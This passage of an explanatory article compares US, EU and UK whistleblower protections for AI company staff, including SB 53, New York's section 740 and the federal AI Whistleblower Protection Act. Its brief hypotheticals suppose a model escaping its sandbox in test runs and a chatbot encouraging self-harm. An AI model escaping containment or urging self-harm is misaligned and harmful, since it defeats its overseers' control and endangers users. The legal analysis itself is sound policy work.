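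The most useful remedy may be a quick court order to stop the company from retaliating, at least temporarily. A court can issue one once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and in deciding, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. The order stays in force while the company appeals, though the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. The order does not delay the launch she objected to.

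A court can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. But Luskin points out that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it allows arbitration agreements, under which a private arbitrator hears the dispute instead of a court. The omission of those remedies is less serious for an employee whose report also qualifies under another California law, because the employee can use that law's remedies too.

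No retaliation case under SB 53 seems to have become public in 2026. Devin Kim's suit against xAI concerns a dismissal in September 2025, before the law took effect. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about disclosures from covered employees. The report should show whether any employees are making disclosures, but probably not whether their warnings were right.

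### The laws that protect other employees

The marketing employee can turn to section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry. It covers reports to the government, or to someone at the company with authority over her or the power to deal with the problem, if she has reasonable cause to believe her information shows a breach of the law. Under SB 53, employees outside its own definition can use section 1102.5 to report violations of the new law. So if she learned that the company had broken its published framework, she could report it even though catastrophic risk is not her job.

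Her actual concern may fall under another Californian statute, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If her employer's chatbot counts as a companion and the company has no such protocol, she has a possible violation to report. Her position is weaker before launch, when the company can say it hasn't broken any law yet because no customer has used the product. If the company has a protocol and the chatbot encourages self-harm anyway, she may have no violation to report.

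California also lets employees sue for wrongful discharge when a dismissal violates public policy. Luskin argues that this older rule gives AI staff significant rights without SB 53's difficult definitions. But it helps only after a dismissal, and an employee deciding whether to speak can't be sure which public policies a judge will accept.

New York's rule is simpler for both employees. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the activity breaks no law. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. An employee who goes to a public authority must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious. The marketing employee could tell her manager about the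 chatbot and, if he did nothing, tell the state's attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act will add duties for frontier developers when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text published by the New York State Senate describes written safety protocols to reduce the risk of critical harm. Once such duties are law, an employee can report a breach under section 740 without having to show how dangerous it is.

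Illinois has passed its own frontier AI safety law, SB 315. The state had already widened its general whistleblower statute in 2025 to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to health or safety. Someone who works at an AI company in Chicago may therefore be better protected than someone doing the same job in San Francisco.

Federal securities laws protect people who report that a company is deceiving investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 it has protected only employees who report to the SEC before the company retaliates. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but it mainly covers listed companies and their contractors.

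Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, an employee who tells only her manager that the company is misleading investors can rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Before the listing, she could not rely on either act. If the company retaliates, she can seek reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses, and it cannot use an agreement signed in advance to force the case into arbitration. She must usually file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation.

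Neither act protects an employee just for giving a safety warning. Like the paracetamol tester, the marketing employee would have a securities violation to report only if the company had misled investors about what she found. Failing to mention the risk could count as misleading them if it was important enough to investors.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act, and under the act's original timetable this took effect on 2 August 2026. Employees can report through an internal channel or directly to a designated authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

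The Directive goes further than American law in two ways. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The Directive can also protect an employee who goes to the press. Generally, she must first have reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authority would be risky or futile.

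To be protected, an employee still has to report a breach of the law, and each member state has its own version of the rules. The researcher in a French office would probably rely on the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. The marketing employee could also rely on EU product safety and consumer protection rules, which the Directive already covered.

British law fits the marketing employee's case much better. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reports that the health or safety of "any individual" is likely to be endangered, if she reasonably believes this and thinks that reporting it is in the public interest. She doesn't have to show that there would be 50 victims or that a law was broken. Telling her employer is the simplest protected route. Reporting to a regulator requires more evidence, and going to a journalist is protected only under strict conditions.

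### What the federal bill would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI staff throughout the United States a rule closer to New York's. The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem (U.S. Senate, 2025). An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to the public.

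The bill's wording refers to a failure to respond to a danger, which is slightly narrower than the protection for reports of dangers that supporters usually describe. When the marketing employee first tells her manager about the chatbot, the company has had no chance to respond. If he dismissed her that afternoon, the company's lawyers could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond to one. A court might reject this argument, since accepting it would punish her for speaking early, and might treat the planned launch as the failure. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to protect reports of the danger itself.

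The bill sets no minimum number of deaths that a reported danger must threaten. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. In cases about government employees, courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. By those criteria, a general warning that superintelligence could kill everyone would be hard to protect, however sincere the employee. A report that a model left its sandbox in three of 40 test runs, and that the company plans to connect it to the internet on Monday, would be much stronger.

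The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500. It does not limit protection to staff who work on catastrophic risks, so a marketing employee would qualify as well as a researcher. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers would be protected when they report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to Congress.wiki. She could get her job back and twice her lost pay. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, she would lose $450,000 and could receive $900,000. That is a deterrent to an ordinary employer, but it is less than half of the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. Whether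 she could also recover lost shares might matter more to her than double back pay.

The bill would give employees six years to bring a claim. Unlike SB 53, it would also prevent companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration or making employees sign away their rights. Arbitration is usually private, so an employee's former colleagues might never hear that she had won. An open court case would show them whether the law worked and force the company to defend its reasons in public.

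### Gaps and objections

Supporters want more than the bill offers. Sayidali and colleagues think it does not yet deal with all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward, whereas the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful penalty. A reward could help make up for the shares or future salary an employee may lose, but it could also tempt someone to delay reporting until a small violation had become a large one. Rewards funded by penalties are also poorly suited to safety warnings, because a company that fixes a danger in time may never pay a penalty.

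The bill would also leave staff unprotected when they talk to outside evaluators. This gap was small when Grassley introduced the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since let evaluators in, and an evaluator may now be the outsider best able to check the researcher's claim. Congress could protect reports to evaluators the company has approved without protecting every conversation with an outside group.

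The industry's main objection is that whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets. That concern is fair for reports to the press, but the bill does not protect those. The objection is even weaker against SB 53, which exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them. A dishonest employee could still send a regulator far more technical detail than the complaint needed. Requiring employees to disclose only what is reasonably necessary would reduce that risk, but it would also give companies another point to dispute in court.

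A company might also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for a field in which experts disagree about what is dangerous. A safety researcher who was overruled on almost any launch could call the decision a failure to respond appropriately, and her manager might then hesitate to discipline her for poor work. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes only some weak claims. SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by using numerical thresholds, but it leaves out the marketing employee and everyone like her. The bill's supporters have the better argument here, because an employer who keeps an unsatisfactory employee for a few extra months loses less than the public could lose if another employee stays silent about a real danger.

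Opponents of state laws instead object that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. President Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). He told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and said that a single national framework would help the country keep pace with China. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but Congress could override the law.

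### How the bill stalled

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has support from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reports that 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has to consider the bill. Legisletter's page on the bill, last updated in June 2026, showed no progress beyond its referral to that committee.

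In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as something it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues write that this version is stronger because it covers contractors as well as employees. But according to Legal 500, the original bill already covers independent contractors. The amendment may also cover people who work for a contracting company, such as a rating platform, but this is unclear from the two descriptions.

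In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is fast because it avoids a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 does not report who objected or why. The failure is therefore little indication of how many senators oppose the bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked bills this way during the last week before the election campaign, including one on children's online safety.

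Broader talks on AI safety between Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were stalled at the same time. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The dispute over state laws

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a larger House proposal, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft with its own whistleblower protections. They split it into separate bills because it fell under the jurisdiction of up to eight committees. The House Science Committee approved the bills sent to it that summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

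The draft would have overridden, or pre-empted, state laws on how companies build AI models. The pre-emption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The replacement rules are in a separate U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside review.

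Federal pre-emption could weaken protection for both employees. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the researcher might lose its ban on retaliation, its anonymous channel and its demanding burden of proof for employers. SB 53 does not cover the marketing employee directly, but she could lose some of her protection under Section 1102.5. That section protects reports of broken laws, so it would not cover a report that the company had ignored a framework requirement that was no longer law.

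New federal duties would make up for part of the loss, because section 1102.5 also protects reports that a company has broken federal law. The result would depend on whether Congress replaced the state duties when it removed them, and whether it included whistleblower protections at least as strong as California's.

The November elections made a complete override of state laws less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Under that version, a stronger state protection could survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

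At the start of December, Grassley's protections could still become law that month as part of the defence bill, but it was not clear whether the final text would include them. Much of the recent bargaining over AI in that bill concerned exports of advanced chips to China. If the whistleblower act does not pass before the old Congress ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In the new Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate. The act has a better chance of getting those votes than a bill that divides the parties, because Republicans such as Grassley already support it.

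### Who is protected, and when

The table shows how each law and the federal bill would apply to the two employees. It assumes that each employee works where the law applies, reasonably believes what she reports, and reports it before the company acts against her. For Europe and Britain, a suitable regulator replaces the state attorney general.

| Law or bill | Marketing employee tells a manager or the state attorney general | Risk researcher tells a manager or the state attorney general | Either tells an outside evaluator or a journalist |
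|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No; neither her job nor the danger qualifies | Yes, about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules | No |
| California's section 1102.5 | Only if her information shows a broken law | Only if her information shows a broken law, which can include SB 53 | No |
| New York's section 740 | Probably; she should usually tell the company first | Probably, on the same terms | No |
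| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Manager only, about deceiving investors at a listed company | The same | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Manager: probably, if the company has failed to respond. State attorney general: unclear | The same | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if she reports a breach of EU law | The same | Evaluator: generally no. Journalist: in limited circumstances |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Manager: yes. Regulator: with stronger evidence | The same | Only under strict conditions |

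In California, the marketing employee's best chance of protection is to connect her finding to a legal duty. Section 1102.5 is more likely to protect her if she writes "we have no working protocol for preventing self-harm content" than if she writes only the more alarming "the chatbot tells people to hurt themselves." She could put both in the same message to her manager. The researcher should likewise name the part of the safety framework that she thinks the company has broken, as well as explain how the model might escape.

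A conversation marked "no" in the last column may still be legal and go unpunished by the company. If the researcher worked at Anthropic, she could rely on its permission to speak to METR, but that permission comes from the company, not from these statutes. She would be safest if she also sent her report to someone on SB 53's list.

Speaking to several people can complicate a case. Suppose the researcher reports the danger to the Attorney General on Monday, gives a journalist confidential test results on Tuesday, and is dismissed on Friday. Her report to the Attorney General remains protected, and she may be able to show that it contributed to the decision. But the company can answer that it dismisses everyone who leaks confidential results. If it has records of doing so, it may be able to prove that it would have dismissed her even without that report.
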